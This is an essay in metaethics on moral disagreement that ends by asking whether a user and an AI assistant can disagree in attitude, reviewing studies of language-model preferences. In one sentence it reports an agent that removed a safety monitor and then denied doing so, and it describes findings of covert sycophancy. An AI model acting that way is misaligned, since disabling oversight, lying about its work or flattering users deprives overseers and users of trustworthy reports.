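Defenders of the metalinguistic view could say that the real dispute is over which standard should guide people's decisions. Finlay replied that this dispute isn't linguistic, and that it still isn't the dispute Jeremy and Immanuel are having about lying to murderers. Jeremy's standard has implications for countless other questions. If rejecting Immanuel's standard were enough to disagree with him about lying to murderers, Jeremy could do so just by saying that magistrates ought sometimes to convict the innocent for the greater good.

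The proposal also makes agreement hard to explain. Suppose both men's standards require returning a lost wallet. They agree that one ought to return it, although they still reject each other's standards and each could deny what the other literally says without contradicting himself. A quasi-expressivist can say that they agree because they both favour returning it.

Finlay added that people often can't tell whether they have different standards or only different beliefs about what a shared standard requires. So on the metalinguistic view, they often wouldn't know whether they were arguing about what to do or about a word. Plunkett and Sundell think ordinary speakers may well be mistaken about this. On Finlay's view, not knowing matters less, since the speakers' attitudes to the action clash either way.

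These objections don't refute Plunkett and Sundell's main conclusion, which is that philosophers can't infer from a disagreement that the two sides mean the same thing. Plunkett and Sundell did not argue that any particular area of moral talk has to be metalinguistic. Quasi-expressivists also reject the inference from disagreement to shared meaning.

### "That's false"

If one person says that Elmer ought to receive the inheritance, another can answer "No" or even "That's false." But if two friends are planning dinner and one says "I like Mexican", the other can't sensibly answer, "That's false, I like Thai." The friends want incompatible things, as Stevenson's two diners did. If moral disagreement is also a clash of attitudes, a quasi-expressivist has to explain why people can sensibly say "that's false" in the dispute about Elmer but not in the one about dinner.

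In 2010, Björnsson and Finlay pointed out that people don't always use "true" and "false" to assess exactly what someone has said. If one person says "I was told that Sally stole the money", another may answer, "Yes, that's true, she did", meaning that Sally stole the money rather than that the speaker was told so. They proposed that people who reject Huck's claim that he ought to turn in Jim are similarly assessing the most relevant related claim, which is what his sentence would mean by their own standard. By that standard, the claim is false.

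McKenna, in *Disagreeing about 'ought'* (2014), accepted their explanation of how advice meets deliberation but rejected this further step. In his example, a rescuer searching for a lost child says she ought to go to well A. Someone watching on closed-circuit television has better evidence and says the rescuer ought to go to well B. The observer can say "No, she's wrong" and also "What she said is false". McKenna compared this with a conversation in which Frank says he loves haggis. Stephen can reply, "No way! Haggis is disgusting." But it would be bizarre for him to say, "What you said is false. Haggis is disgusting." McKenna concluded that a clash of attitudes makes "no" appropriate, and perhaps "you're wrong", but not "what you said is false".

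McKenna considered the reply that the observer is calling false what the rescuer's sentence would mean given the observer's information. He answered that the clash of attitudes would then have nothing to do with why "false" is appropriate. This describes the 2010 theory fairly, but it's less clear that it is a fault. McKenna had already allowed that what two people disagree about may differ from what one of them calls false, provided that a shared concern, such as finding the child, connects the two. He gives little reason to require that a single fact explain both the disagreement and every phrase people use to express it.

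Another example caused more trouble for this solution. Suppose one friend says, "I prefer that we have Mexican for dinner," and the other answers, "That's false." If people assessed a sentence by what they would mean by it, listeners would take the second friend to be saying that he himself doesn't prefer Mexican, but nobody would understand him that way. By 2017, Finlay no longer thought the solution was enough by itself. He also thought that "that's false" should refer to something the first speaker actually put forward.

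His newer explanation is that people don't fully realise that "ought" depends on standards. Two people can see that they disagree about Elmer and that one has asserted a sentence the other denies, so they naturally assume they are disputing a single claim. Often they are, because many moral disputes are about what a shared standard requires, and these are hard to tell from the rest. Everybody knows that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, so nobody makes the same mistake in the dinner example.

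This also answers McKenna, because the clash of attitudes is now part of the explanation. People say "that's false" partly because they correctly sense that they disagree but are wrong about what the disagreement consists in.

This explanation assumes that speakers fail to see how "ought" works, and in 2010 Björnsson and Finlay had called their own solution more charitable than one that relies on such a failure. A critic can also say that if people consistently treat "ought" as making a single claim, this is evidence that it does. Moore made a similar point to Stevenson, that the appearance of contradiction is some evidence of a real one. Finlay replied that people aren't consistent about it. In surveys, many are reluctant to call either side wrong when the two clearly have different standards, and he suggested that people differ in how aware they are that "ought" is relative to standards.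 This makes the way people use "that's false" compatible with contextualism, but it doesn't favour contextualism over the simpler view that the two speakers contradict each other, so contextualists need other reasons for their theory.

### What Finlay keeps of Stevenson

Finlay keeps Stevenson's central idea that people can disagree, or agree, through their attitudes to an action even when their statements are logically compatible. He drops the motive condition because he doesn't think people have to want to change each other's attitudes to disagree. Immanuel and Jeremy can therefore disagree without having heard of each other. In the 2014 paper, robustness replaces the motive condition. Someone's preference can resist another person's even if they are happy to leave that person alone.

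Finlay also drops emotive meaning. He thinks that, taken literally, a moral sentence only describes how an action relates to a goal. Listeners infer the speaker's attitude from the speaker's choice to mention that relation.

On a theory like this, science could in principle establish some moral claims. If Jeremy means that lying to the murderer is necessary for maximising happiness, investigators could find out whether he is right. This violates Stevenson's requirement that science alone not settle what is good, but Finlay can still explain why people may accept all the evidence and keep disagreeing. Immanuel could accept all the investigators' findings about happiness and still oppose the lie.

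## Does a moral disagreement show that someone is mistaken?

If one traveller believes that the last train has left and another believes that it hasn't, one of them is mistaken, and both have a reason to check. But two people can disagree in attitude without either being mistaken, as when Stevenson's two diners want to go to different restaurants. If Jane and Eric's disagreement about eating meat is only a disagreement in attitude, perhaps neither of them is mistaken.

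Many people would find it hard to accept that a moral disagreement can occur without anyone being mistaken. Sodoma (2023) notes that moral disagreements seem to give people a reason to reconsider their views, and that philosophers often assume this is because disagreement indicates a mistake. People also tell their moral opponents that they are wrong, which they wouldn't say to someone who merely preferred a quieter restaurant. Many philosophers have taken this way of talking as evidence that moral questions have a single right answer.

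### Succeeding and being called right

Björnsson argued in *Disagreement, correctness, and the evidence for metaethical absolutism* (2015) that this evidence is weaker than it looks. He defines absolutism as the view that everyone who judges whether an act is wrong is trying to get the same thing right. His definition depends on a judgement's success conditions, the conditions under which a person achieves the aim she has simply by making that judgement. Someone who asks herself whether Belgium has a king may also want to test her memory, but that is a further aim. Her judgement succeeds if she is right about whether Belgium has one.

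Some questions have the same success conditions for everyone. Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, gives the example of two people who each multiply 936 by 724. If they reach the same answer, either both have succeeded or both have failed. Gus and Tibus, by contrast, are each looking in a vending machine for something to eat on the way home that suits their own taste. If both conclude that the machine contains something tasty, one may have succeeded and the other failed, because their tastes differ.

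A person can also succeed in what they were trying to do when making a judgement, even if others won't call the judgement right. Suppose Gus points to a snack and says, "There's something tasty!" If he would enjoy it, he has succeeded, even though people who find the snack disgusting won't say that he is right. Moral judgements might work similarly. Immanuel and Jeremy, who disagree about lying to a murderer, might each succeed by the standard he was trying to apply and still call the other's judgement false.

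### Marmite and a missing cat

Björnsson lists four features that people seem to find both in moral disputes and in plainly factual ones:

1. Anyone who agrees with one side disagrees with the other.
2. If one side is correct, the other is incorrect.
3. Whether a claim is correct doesn't depend on the speaker's attitude to the thing.
4. Nobody can settle the dispute by saying that the claim is true relative to one standard and false relative to another.

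Claims about what is "to the left" have none of these features when the speakers are facing different directions. Absolutists have a simple explanation for why moral disputes are different: the two sides are trying to get the same thing right.

Björnsson replies that some of the features also appear when people are trying to get different things right. Suppose Gus tries Marmite and calls it tasty, while Tibus tries it and says it isn't, each judging only by his own palate. Anyone who agrees with Gus still disagrees with Tibus, but many people would hesitate to say that either Gus or Tibus must be mistaken.

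Claims about what is likely can have all four features. Alicia is looking for a cat called Felix. Basil tells her that Felix is likely to be in the orchard, because the birds are there today. Claudia, who saw Felix heading for the stream, says, "I think that's wrong." Her remark is natural, even though Basil was only trying to work out what was likely given his own evidence, and may have done that well. If everyone later learns that Felix was in the back yard all along, they will probably reassess the two claims. They can say that Basil and Claudia were each correct given what they knew.

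### What people use moral claims to do

Björnsson explains these patterns by the function of claims in communication. People characteristically make claims to get their hearers to form a judgement. To accept a claim is to form that judgement, and to reject it is to form the contrary one. Two claims disagree when accepting one would mean rejecting the other. For instance, when Gus says that Marmite is tasty, the function of his claim is to make hearers expect to enjoy it. Nobody can coherently expect both to enjoy it and not to, so his claim disagrees with Tibus's, whatever each man was trying to find out.

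Calling a claim correct is a separate matter. Björnsson proposed that people call a claim correct when they think accepting it would meet the fundamental standard for judgements of that kind, which determines what counts as evidence for them. For ordinary factual judgements, the standard is matching the facts. For judgements of taste, it is each person's own palate, so people with different palates share no standard. For judgements of likelihood, people prefer more evidence to less, so Claudia can call Basil wrong because of something he had no way of knowing.

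Björnsson needs two assumptions to extend this account to morality. The first is that moral claims have a practical function, which hearers can fulfil even if they judge by different principles. For example, calling an act wrong might serve to dispose hearers to feel anger or another negative emotion towards the person who did it. The second is that people hold everyone's moral judgements to one standard, even if they are trying to get different things right when they judge. They would have a motive to do this if they use moral talk to align their attitudes with one another's.

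If both assumptions are true, people will say that one side in a moral dispute must be incorrect, whether or not absolutism is true. Björnsson did not try to prove the assumptions, and he allowed that absolutism may be true. He concluded only that philosophers can't infer absolutism from the way people talk.

The assumption about a single standard needs more defence than he gave it. If Immanuel and Jeremy each treat a certain standard as deciding what counts as evidence for any moral judgement, it is natural to say that each is trying to meet that standard when he makes one. If they share a standard, they are trying to get the same thing right, as absolutists say. But their standards may differ, with each man applying his own to everybody. They will then agree that one of them is incorrect, but not about what makes a moral judgement incorrect. This possibility is enough for Björnsson's purpose.

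In the later work, he added that even absolutists can't assume they have explained why people call their moral opponents incorrect. If people do this without evidence that both sides are concerned with the same thing, the truth of absolutism doesn't straightforwardly explain it. The other evidence doesn't clearly favour absolutism either. Some people base obligations on agreements, some on rights and some on enlightened self-interest, which suggests that they may be trying to get different things right. Even Boyd, who holds that "good" refers to a single property, takes seriously the possibility that it tracks several incompatible ways for humans to flourish.

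### Asking people whether someone must be wrong

Early surveys suggested that people think one side in a moral dispute must be wrong. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, participants considered two people who disagreed about whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. About 78% said that one was right and the other wrong.

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that people said at least one side in a moral disagreement must be mistaken because they were picturing two people much like themselves. Similarly, they suggested, an American may say that anyone who denies that January is a winter month is wrong, but reconsider when reminded that January is a summer month in Australia.

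In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and about Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. The students imagined a classmate who thinks each act is wrong and another person who thinks it is permissible. The researchers described this other person as an ordinary student at the college, a member of an isolated warrior culture in the Amazon, or an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Students rated their agreement that at least one of the two must be wrong from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 5.4 for the fellow student, 4.4 for the Amazonian and 3.2 for the extraterrestrial.

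A sample of 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern, though more weakly. The researchers also asked 61 students in South Carolina about all three characters, so that each student could compare their own answers. Their average answers were 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, which suggests that the students thought it right to treat the characters differently. Another study, with 118 students, varied whether the attacker was American or Algerian. The attacker's nationality made no overall difference, but the identity of the person judging the attack again did.

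The students were less relativist about factual questions than about moral ones. When 88 students at Duke University considered disagreements between a classmate and the Amazonian, their average rating was 5.5 for factual questions, such as whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. It was 3.3 for moral questions, such as whether it was wrong for a man to rob the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday.

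A final study, with 90 Duke students, tested whether people were using "wrong" to mean "unreasonable". On the moral questions, the students tended to deny that at least one of the two people must have an incorrect belief (an average of 2.9), but were more willing to say that at least one must lack a good reason for their belief (4.4). So they were apparently not just excusing the Amazonian for reasoning well from a different upbringing.

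### Disagreement without a mistake

Khoo and Knobe's *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* measured judgements about disagreement, which these studies did not, separately from judgements about mistakes. In the first experiment, 248 people read that Jim overhears someone say that Dylan did nothing morally wrong and interrupts, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Depending on the version, the other speaker is a student named Sam, a member of an Amazonian tribe, or an extraterrestrial. Some participants rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No", and others rated whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect. In the second experiment, with 521 people, Jim did not say "No", and the researchers asked directly whether the speakers disagree. The table gives the average ratings, again from 1 to 7.

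| Who disagrees with Jim | "No" is appropriate (experiment 1) | One must be incorrect (experiment 1) | They disagree (experiment 2) | One must be incorrect (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam, a student | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Member of an Amazonian tribe | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

As the other speaker became more alien, people were less inclined to say that one of the two must be incorrect, but they remained about as sure that the two disagreed. A third experiment, with 299 people, found no such gap for a factual question. When Jim corrected an extraterrestrial who said that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter, people agreed, on average, that his "No" was appropriate (5.6) and that one of the two must be incorrect (5.2). For the stabbing, the averages were 5.1 and 3.7.

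The results count against Moore, who thought it obvious that when two people dispute about right and wrong, each denies exactly what the other asserts. Khoo and Knobe's participants clearly saw the speakers as disagreeing, but many didn't infer that one speaker must be incorrect.

Khoo and Knobe suggest that speakers disagree when they propose incompatible changes to what everyone in the conversation accepts. When Jim calls the stabbing wrong, he proposes norms for people to live by, and the extraterrestrial opposes them. Their proposals conflict even if each claim is true by the speaker's own norms. Khoo and Knobe allow that other theories could explain their results, including Björnsson and Finlay's view that the speakers' attitudes conflict.

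The averages for the extraterrestrial, 3.8 and 4.2, are close to the midpoint of the scale, so participants as a group were not convinced that both speakers could be correct. Jim speaks up in every story, so the experiments concern the activity of disagreement and don't show whether people would say that Jim disagrees with an extraterrestrial he has never met.

### Did people understand the question?

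FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the 2011 research, published in 2018, and classes it as successful. But *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (Bush and Moss, 2020) points out that a replication doesn't show that participants understood the question as the researchers intended.

In a survey by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, participants explained why another person might disagree with them on a moral issue. Goodwin and Darley excluded 7 of 102 answers because those participants had misunderstood the disagreement. Bush and Moss reread the answers and found that only about 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral views. Another 44% gave some other explanation. One participant, for example, thought that a person who saw nothing wrong with robbing a bank must be imagining extreme circumstances.

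People also give apparently relativist answers to questions that plainly have one right answer. In a survey that Bush and Moss describe, 45% of Americans said that two people could both be correct if they disagreed about whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. Hardly any of them can have thought that he both drank wine that day and didn't. They probably meant that either person might be right, since nobody knows.

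Uncertainty is less likely to explain the answers about Dylan, because few participants can have been unsure whether stabbing a passer-by is wrong. But the Caesar result weakens Khoo and Knobe's argument about the meaning of moral words. They reasoned that if the meaning of "wrong" guaranteed that one speaker is incorrect, people who know English would say so. When two speakers disagree about whether Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday, the meaning of the sentence does guarantee that one is incorrect, yet almost half of the people surveyed didn't say so.

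Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, raised a problem with the stories. Participants may have assumed that the Amazonian or the extraterrestrial misunderstood what Dylan did, perhaps taking the stabbing for a ritual the victim had consented to. The two characters would then be judging different acts, and both could be correct even if relativism is false. Sousa and colleagues replicated the 2011 pattern and asked participants how they thought each character understood the act. The answers supported their suspicion. When they changed the stories to fix this, most people said that only one side was correct.

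This criticism is more damaging than the one about Caesar, because it applies to the same kind of story and the answers changed when the researchers fixed the problem. But Sousa and colleagues were defending only the limited claim that people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong if they see it as unjust. People who disagree about eating meat often disagree about whether it involves any injustice, so these results don't show what people would say about Jane and Eric.

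### What surveys can and can't settle

Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, argues that most of these surveys measure whether people think both sides could be right, not whether they believe in objective moral truth. If two Americans disagree about which side of the road to drive on in the United States, one of them is wrong, even though only convention settles the answer. Someone who thinks that morality depends on culture will likewise say that when two people from the same culture disagree about a moral question, one of them must be wrong. Beebe argues that the best explanation of the survey answers is that ordinary people use words like "wrong" with contents that vary with context.

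That would help contextualists, but surveys can't show whether anyone in a moral dispute is mistaken. In Khoo and Knobe's own comparison, a person in one place says, "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second", and a person somewhere else says that the speed of light "here" is not 186,000 miles per second. Anyone who knows that light travels at the same speed in both places will say that one of them must be incorrect. That answer depends on physics as well as on the meaning of "here". Similarly, respondents who say that Jim and the extraterrestrial could both be correct might say so because they understand the word "wrong", or because they have a false theory of morality.

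Surveys can therefore test what philosophers say about ordinary thought. A philosopher who argues that morality must be objective because everyone treats it that way needs evidence that they do, and the evidence so far is mixed. Even if everyone does treat morality as objective, they could be mistaken.

### Can opposed views be equally valid?

People may be willing to say that two speakers disagree and that neither is incorrect, but this combination might still make no sense. Relativists want two people to disagree genuinely while their views are equally valid. The philosopher Paul Boghossian thinks that every version of relativism either fails to describe a genuine disagreement or fails to explain how the two views could be equally valid.

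If Immanuel and Jeremy are each describing their own standard, both may be right, but their claims don't conflict. If they disagree about a single claim, their views conflict, but it is hard to see how both could be right. MacFarlane tries to avoid this choice by holding that a claim can be accurate from some standpoints and not others. But anyone who takes up one of those standpoints will count only one side as accurate.

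Stevenson's distinction provides an answer to the first part of the objection, since his diners disagree without either being mistaken. Boghossian could say this isn't what he means by genuine disagreement. But if he means that people genuinely disagree only when their beliefs conflict, he is assuming what Stevenson denied.

The objection about equal validity is harder to answer. Suppose Jeremy says that Immanuel's view is as valid as his own. If he means that it is true by Immanuel's standard, he has conceded very little, since a racist's judgements may also be true by the racist's standard. If he means that Immanuel's view is just as good as his own, he seems to have given up his opposition to it. One diner can admit that the other's taste in restaurants is as good as his own and still want to hear the band. But someone who thinks it wrong to tell a murderer where his victim is hiding opposes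 anyone doing so, even someone who sees nothing wrong with it, so he can't consistently say that the other person's view is just as acceptable.

Boghossian's objection is therefore strong against relativists who want the two sides to regard each other's views as equally good. It doesn't refute Stevenson, who said that people can disagree morally without either having a false belief about the facts, not that opposed moral views are equally valid. Calling their views equally good would be another moral judgement, which he could reject like anybody else.

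### "You're mistaken" as a moral stance

Some expressivists go further and say that their theory allows people to call their moral opponents mistaken. Björnsson describes one such view, on which calling a judgement true may simply express agreement with it. When Jane calls Eric's judgement mistaken, she is then taking a moral stance against it, and she can do this as sincerely as she says that eating meat is wrong. She can add that Eric would still be mistaken if everyone agreed with him, because she holds everyone's judgements to the same standard. Even someone with no opinion about eating meat can say that either Jane or Eric must be mistaken, since nobody could coherently accept both judgements.

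Khoo and Knobe think their results count against expressivists who say this, because many participants did not think that Jim or the extraterrestrial had to be incorrect. An expressivist could answer that those participants were declining to hold an extraterrestrial to human standards, which is also a moral stance. Björnsson had already suggested that some people apply different standards depending on whose judgement they are assessing. Such people might see two speakers as disagreeing without thinking that one must be incorrect, as Khoo and Knobe's participants often did.

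Even if expressivists can explain how people talk, their critics may also want a disagreement to be a sign of error that someone can recognise without taking sides. On the expressivist view, "one of you must be mistaken" means little more than that nobody could accept both judgements. But nobody could accept both diners' plans for the evening either, and we don't conclude that one of the diners is mistaken. Expressivists can say that people need to agree about morality more than about restaurants, and so hold each other to a common standard. This explains why people use the word "mistaken" in moral disputes, but not why Jane should suspect that she is the one who is mistaken.

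They can partly explain this. Jane may accept that some of her attitudes would improve if she knew more or thought more carefully. Eric's disagreement could then alert her to a fact or an argument she has missed. Stevenson gave a similar reason for admitting that some things we approve of may not be right.

But suppose Jane and Eric know all the same facts and have both reasoned well. A cognitivist will say that one of them is still mistaken. An expressivist can say so too, but only by taking a moral stance or by pointing out that nobody could accept both views. On the expressivist's view, there may be nothing that both were trying to get right, and each may have succeeded in what they were trying to do, as Gus and Tibus can when they choose different snacks. So an expressivist can go on calling cruel people mistaken, but can't treat Jane and Eric's disagreement as proof that one of them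 has missed a moral fact.

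## Can a user and an AI system disagree in attitude?

The disagreements discussed so far have all been between people, except for those involving Ridge's dog and the extraterrestrial in Khoo and Knobe's experiments. People obviously favour some things and oppose others, so philosophers could start by asking when people's attitudes conflict. It is less obvious that an AI system has attitudes at all.

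Suppose Nora asks an AI assistant to write a job reference for her friend Leo, whom she used to supervise at a restaurant. The restaurant fired him for missing shifts, but Nora wants the letter to say that he left for a new challenge. The assistant replies that misleading the prospective employer would be wrong, and offers to write an honest letter about Leo's strengths. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learned to predict text from a vast number of examples and that its developer then trained to answer requests.

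### What they might disagree about

Nora may think that Leo has become reliable and that nobody will find out about the lie, while the assistant predicts that he will miss shifts again and lose this job too. That would be a disagreement in belief, if the assistant has beliefs. Nora could test whether the rest of their conflict is rooted in it by giving the assistant good evidence that Leo is now reliable and that the lie will stay secret. If the assistant then writes the letter, it was objecting to the consequences, but if it still refuses, it seems to oppose the deception itself.

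Nora may dislike lying too, but care more about getting Leo a job. She and the assistant would then disagree in attitude about this letter, even though they both disapprove of lies in general.

They may also use "wrong" differently. Perhaps Nora calls an act wrong when it lets down someone who depends on her, while the assistant calls an act wrong when it deceives anyone. Her "it isn't wrong" and the assistant's "it is wrong" could then both be true. Finlay would say that they still disagree, because each conveys an attitude toward the letter. But people can describe a moral code without supporting it, as the historian did with Huck Finn's. The assistant's sentence might only describe a standard common in the text it learned from. If the assistant has no attitude of its own, Finlay's explanation doesn't apply.

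If "wrong" means the same for both of them, their sentences contradict each other. But Nora could also contradict a sentence in an etiquette book, and she would be disagreeing with its author, not with the book.

### What each account asks of the assistant

Stevenson's account requires the assistant to be disposed against something Nora is for. His motive condition adds little here, because in the 1944 wording only one party needs to be discontented, and Nora is.

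What the assistant is disposed against matters more. If it is disposed only against writing false letters itself, Nora could write the letter herself and both could be satisfied, like the man who loves olives and the man who hates them. To disagree with her about misleading the employer, the assistant has to be against the employer being misled, whoever writes the letter. It might show this by declining to polish Nora's own draft, or by suggesting how Leo could explain his dismissal.

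On Ridge's account, the two disagree if honest, candid and non-hypocritical advice from each would conflict. This test seems easier to apply to an assistant than to a dog, because assistants regularly give advice. But what an assistant tells Nora may be a poor guide to what it would advise under Ridge's conditions, since non-hypocritical advisers recommend only what they would be ready to do themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an agent that, according to its developer, OpenAI, removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. If an assistant would lie about its own work in this way, its advice to Nora to be honest would be hypocritical and so wouldn't meet Ridge's conditions.

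Worsnip would ask whether one mind could coherently combine Nora's attitudes with the assistant's. One mind couldn't coherently plan to mislead the employer and also decide against it. But Worsnip counts an incoherence as disagreement only if neither party already has it. If the assistant condemns the lie and then is just as ready to write it, its own attitudes already have this incoherence, and adding Nora's creates no new one.

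For Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, disagreement requires a common project that gives at least one party reason to change. Here the obvious project is the letter. The assistant has reason to change if the aim is to write what Nora asked for, but Nora has reason to change if the aim is a reference that an employer can rely on. Only one party needs a reason, so if Nora has one, the assistant doesn't need reasons of its own. It must still have an attitude and share in the project, and a critic may say that it shares in the project no more than a spellchecker does.

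The accounts agree about an assistant that steadily opposes the lie, but they give different answers about others.

| Case | Stevenson (1944) | Ridge | Worsnip | Bex-Priestley and Shemmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant opposes misleading the employer however Nora words her request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they share a project that gives one of them reason to change |
| It advises honesty, but writes the false letter because the decision is Nora's | Unclear, since it speaks against the letter and acts for it | Yes | Yes, if it still judges the lie wrong | Yes, on the same condition |
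| It won't "hide" the dismissal, but will write an equally misleading letter that "stays positive" | No, since it has no steady attitude to misleading the employer | Unclear, since its advice depends on the wording | Probably not, since its own attitudes already conflict | Unclear, since it may have no attitude that differs from hers |
| They hold opposite views of a stranger's letter, and neither minds | No, they merely differ | Yes | Yes | Only if they share some wider project |

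The second case is awkward for Stevenson because an assistant may oppose the lie but favour letting Nora decide even more strongly. He could say that the assistant has two attitudes and that Nora disagrees with only one of them. Every account has difficulty with the third case, so it matters a good deal how steady actual systems' dispositions are.

### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that large models choose very consistently. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. A model could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders.

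They then tested whether a single ranking could account for the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average value μx and a spread σx, which allows for some wavering. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If two outcomes have averages one unit apart and spreads of one unit each, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time. The larger the model, the better this formula fitted its choices.

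They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

This is the sort of coherence that Worsnip's test needs. But these were only stated preferences, and the models' answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer, most of them taken from Quora. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, although the order of the options heavily influenced several models.

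All 20 models tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgement. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. The size of this second effect implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. If the effect carries over to ordinary conversation, users will hear fewer objections than the models would make under Ridge's condition of full candour. An assistant that writes Nora's letter without comment might still advise against it if it spoke candidly.

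Language models labelled the questions in this experiment, and they agreed only moderately about which questions had which features. Also, a preference about which question to answer isn't an attitude toward its subject, since many people who hate discussing politics have strong political views.

### Preferences that change with the question

Other researchers doubt that such choices reveal anything stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models 180 survey questions about social and political opinions. They changed only the presentation, for instance by listing the answers from "not at all important" to "very important" or the reverse. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation of the average human answers across 15 countries.

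The researchers also had the models compare job application letters. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had rewritten each letter into pairs of versions that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences changed when the researchers asked for reasons before the rating. For some of these values, the preferences also changed when the researchers told a model to answer as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

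Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o appeared to value lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others when it had to favour one side, but it answered "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available. Khan and colleagues concluded that such answers are largely constructed in response to how researchers ask.

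That conclusion is stronger than this result supports. Choosing "no preference" every time is very consistent, and could come from a firm disposition to treat lives equally. A person might also insist that all lives matter equally yet show a bias when forced to choose, and we would learn more about that person from both answers than from either alone. Human survey answers also vary with wording and order, and Khan and colleagues compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with how much reordering the options shifts people's answers.

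*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Its minimum standard for a preference is that the choice stays the same when the labels or order of the options change, and it treats a choice that flips as a response to surface form. By this standard, an assistant that objects to "hiding" the dismissal but not to "leaving it out" has at most an attitude to a word. Across eight descriptions of the scenario, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed.

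In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices, both on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected more than 1.2 million decisions. Changing the task affected the models' choices far more than paraphrasing did. When models compared countries on matters such as culture or democracy, their choices differed significantly between two tasks in 37% of the tests.

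In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the models' broad order of priorities held across tasks, but their trade-offs changed. These trade-offs can be expressed as exchange rates, which estimate how much of one outcome a model treats as worth a given amount of another. Half of the rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 or more. If a model treated one outcome as worth ten of another in one task, a shift of 2.47 would change the ten to about 25 or about four. The shifts were largest for choices about harm, fairness between groups and self-preservation.

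So an assistant might weigh honesty against Leo's prospects differently when Nora asks an ethical question than when it is drafting the letter. A person may do this too, as when a lawyer puts her client first at work in a way she wouldn't defend outside it. Trhlik and colleagues found that the smallest model was the least sensitive to the task and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by Anthropic, was the most. This is compatible with the finding that capable models are more coherent, because a model can have consistent preferences within each task and different ones from task to task. Worsnip's test would then apply within a conversation, where Nora and the assistant might well disagree, but it would be hard to say what the model thinks of such letters in general.

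### How often one model resisted its users

Forced-choice experiments don't show how an assistant treats people like Nora. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on fact. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and classify how Claude had responded to the values users expressed.

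| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of the 308,210 conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing, which accepts the user's concern but offers another perspective | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No clear values to respond to | 35.7% |

When users expressed values, Claude supported those values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. When users expressed a value the researchers labelled "deception", Claude's answers were unusually likely to express honesty, ethical integrity and harm prevention.

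This fits an assistant disposed against deceiving people, but most of the conversations labelled "deception" involved attempts to get round Claude's safeguards and obtain harmful or explicit material. Strong resistance also occurred mostly in response to requests that probably broke Anthropic's rules. Nora's request is milder and more ordinary, so it might well have drawn a gentler response.

The low rate of resistance doesn't show that Claude usually agreed with its users, because most people who ask for help with a speech or a business plan want nothing that anyone would oppose. Huang and colleagues also noted that conversations alone can't fully reveal the values behind them. They counted as a value any consideration that appeared to influence a response, and they saw what Claude wrote to each user only once, so they couldn't tell what it would have written if the same user had asked in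 different words.

### Does the assistant only produce the words?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the assistant is against anything. Its model learned from text in which people often respond to proposals to lie by saying that lying is wrong, and its developer rewarded similar answers. On this view, when the assistant writes "that would be wrong", it is continuing a familiar pattern, much as an actor playing a judge condemns the defendant without having any attitude to him.

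Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, explains that the sentence still impresses us because, if a person gave answers like these, we would assume that the person wanted to be cooperative and believed that the answers were cooperative. A model's answers may or may not have anything similar behind them.

Stevenson's definition supports a fairly strong reply. He treated attitudes as dispositions to be for or against something, so the question is what the assistant would do across a range of situations, not whether it feels anything when it objects. Wang and colleagues use "preference" in much the same way, for a disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences. The actor fails this test because he is friendly to the defendant after the show. An assistant that also declined to lie on Leo's application form, and offered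 honest alternatives each time, would be doing more than reciting a line.

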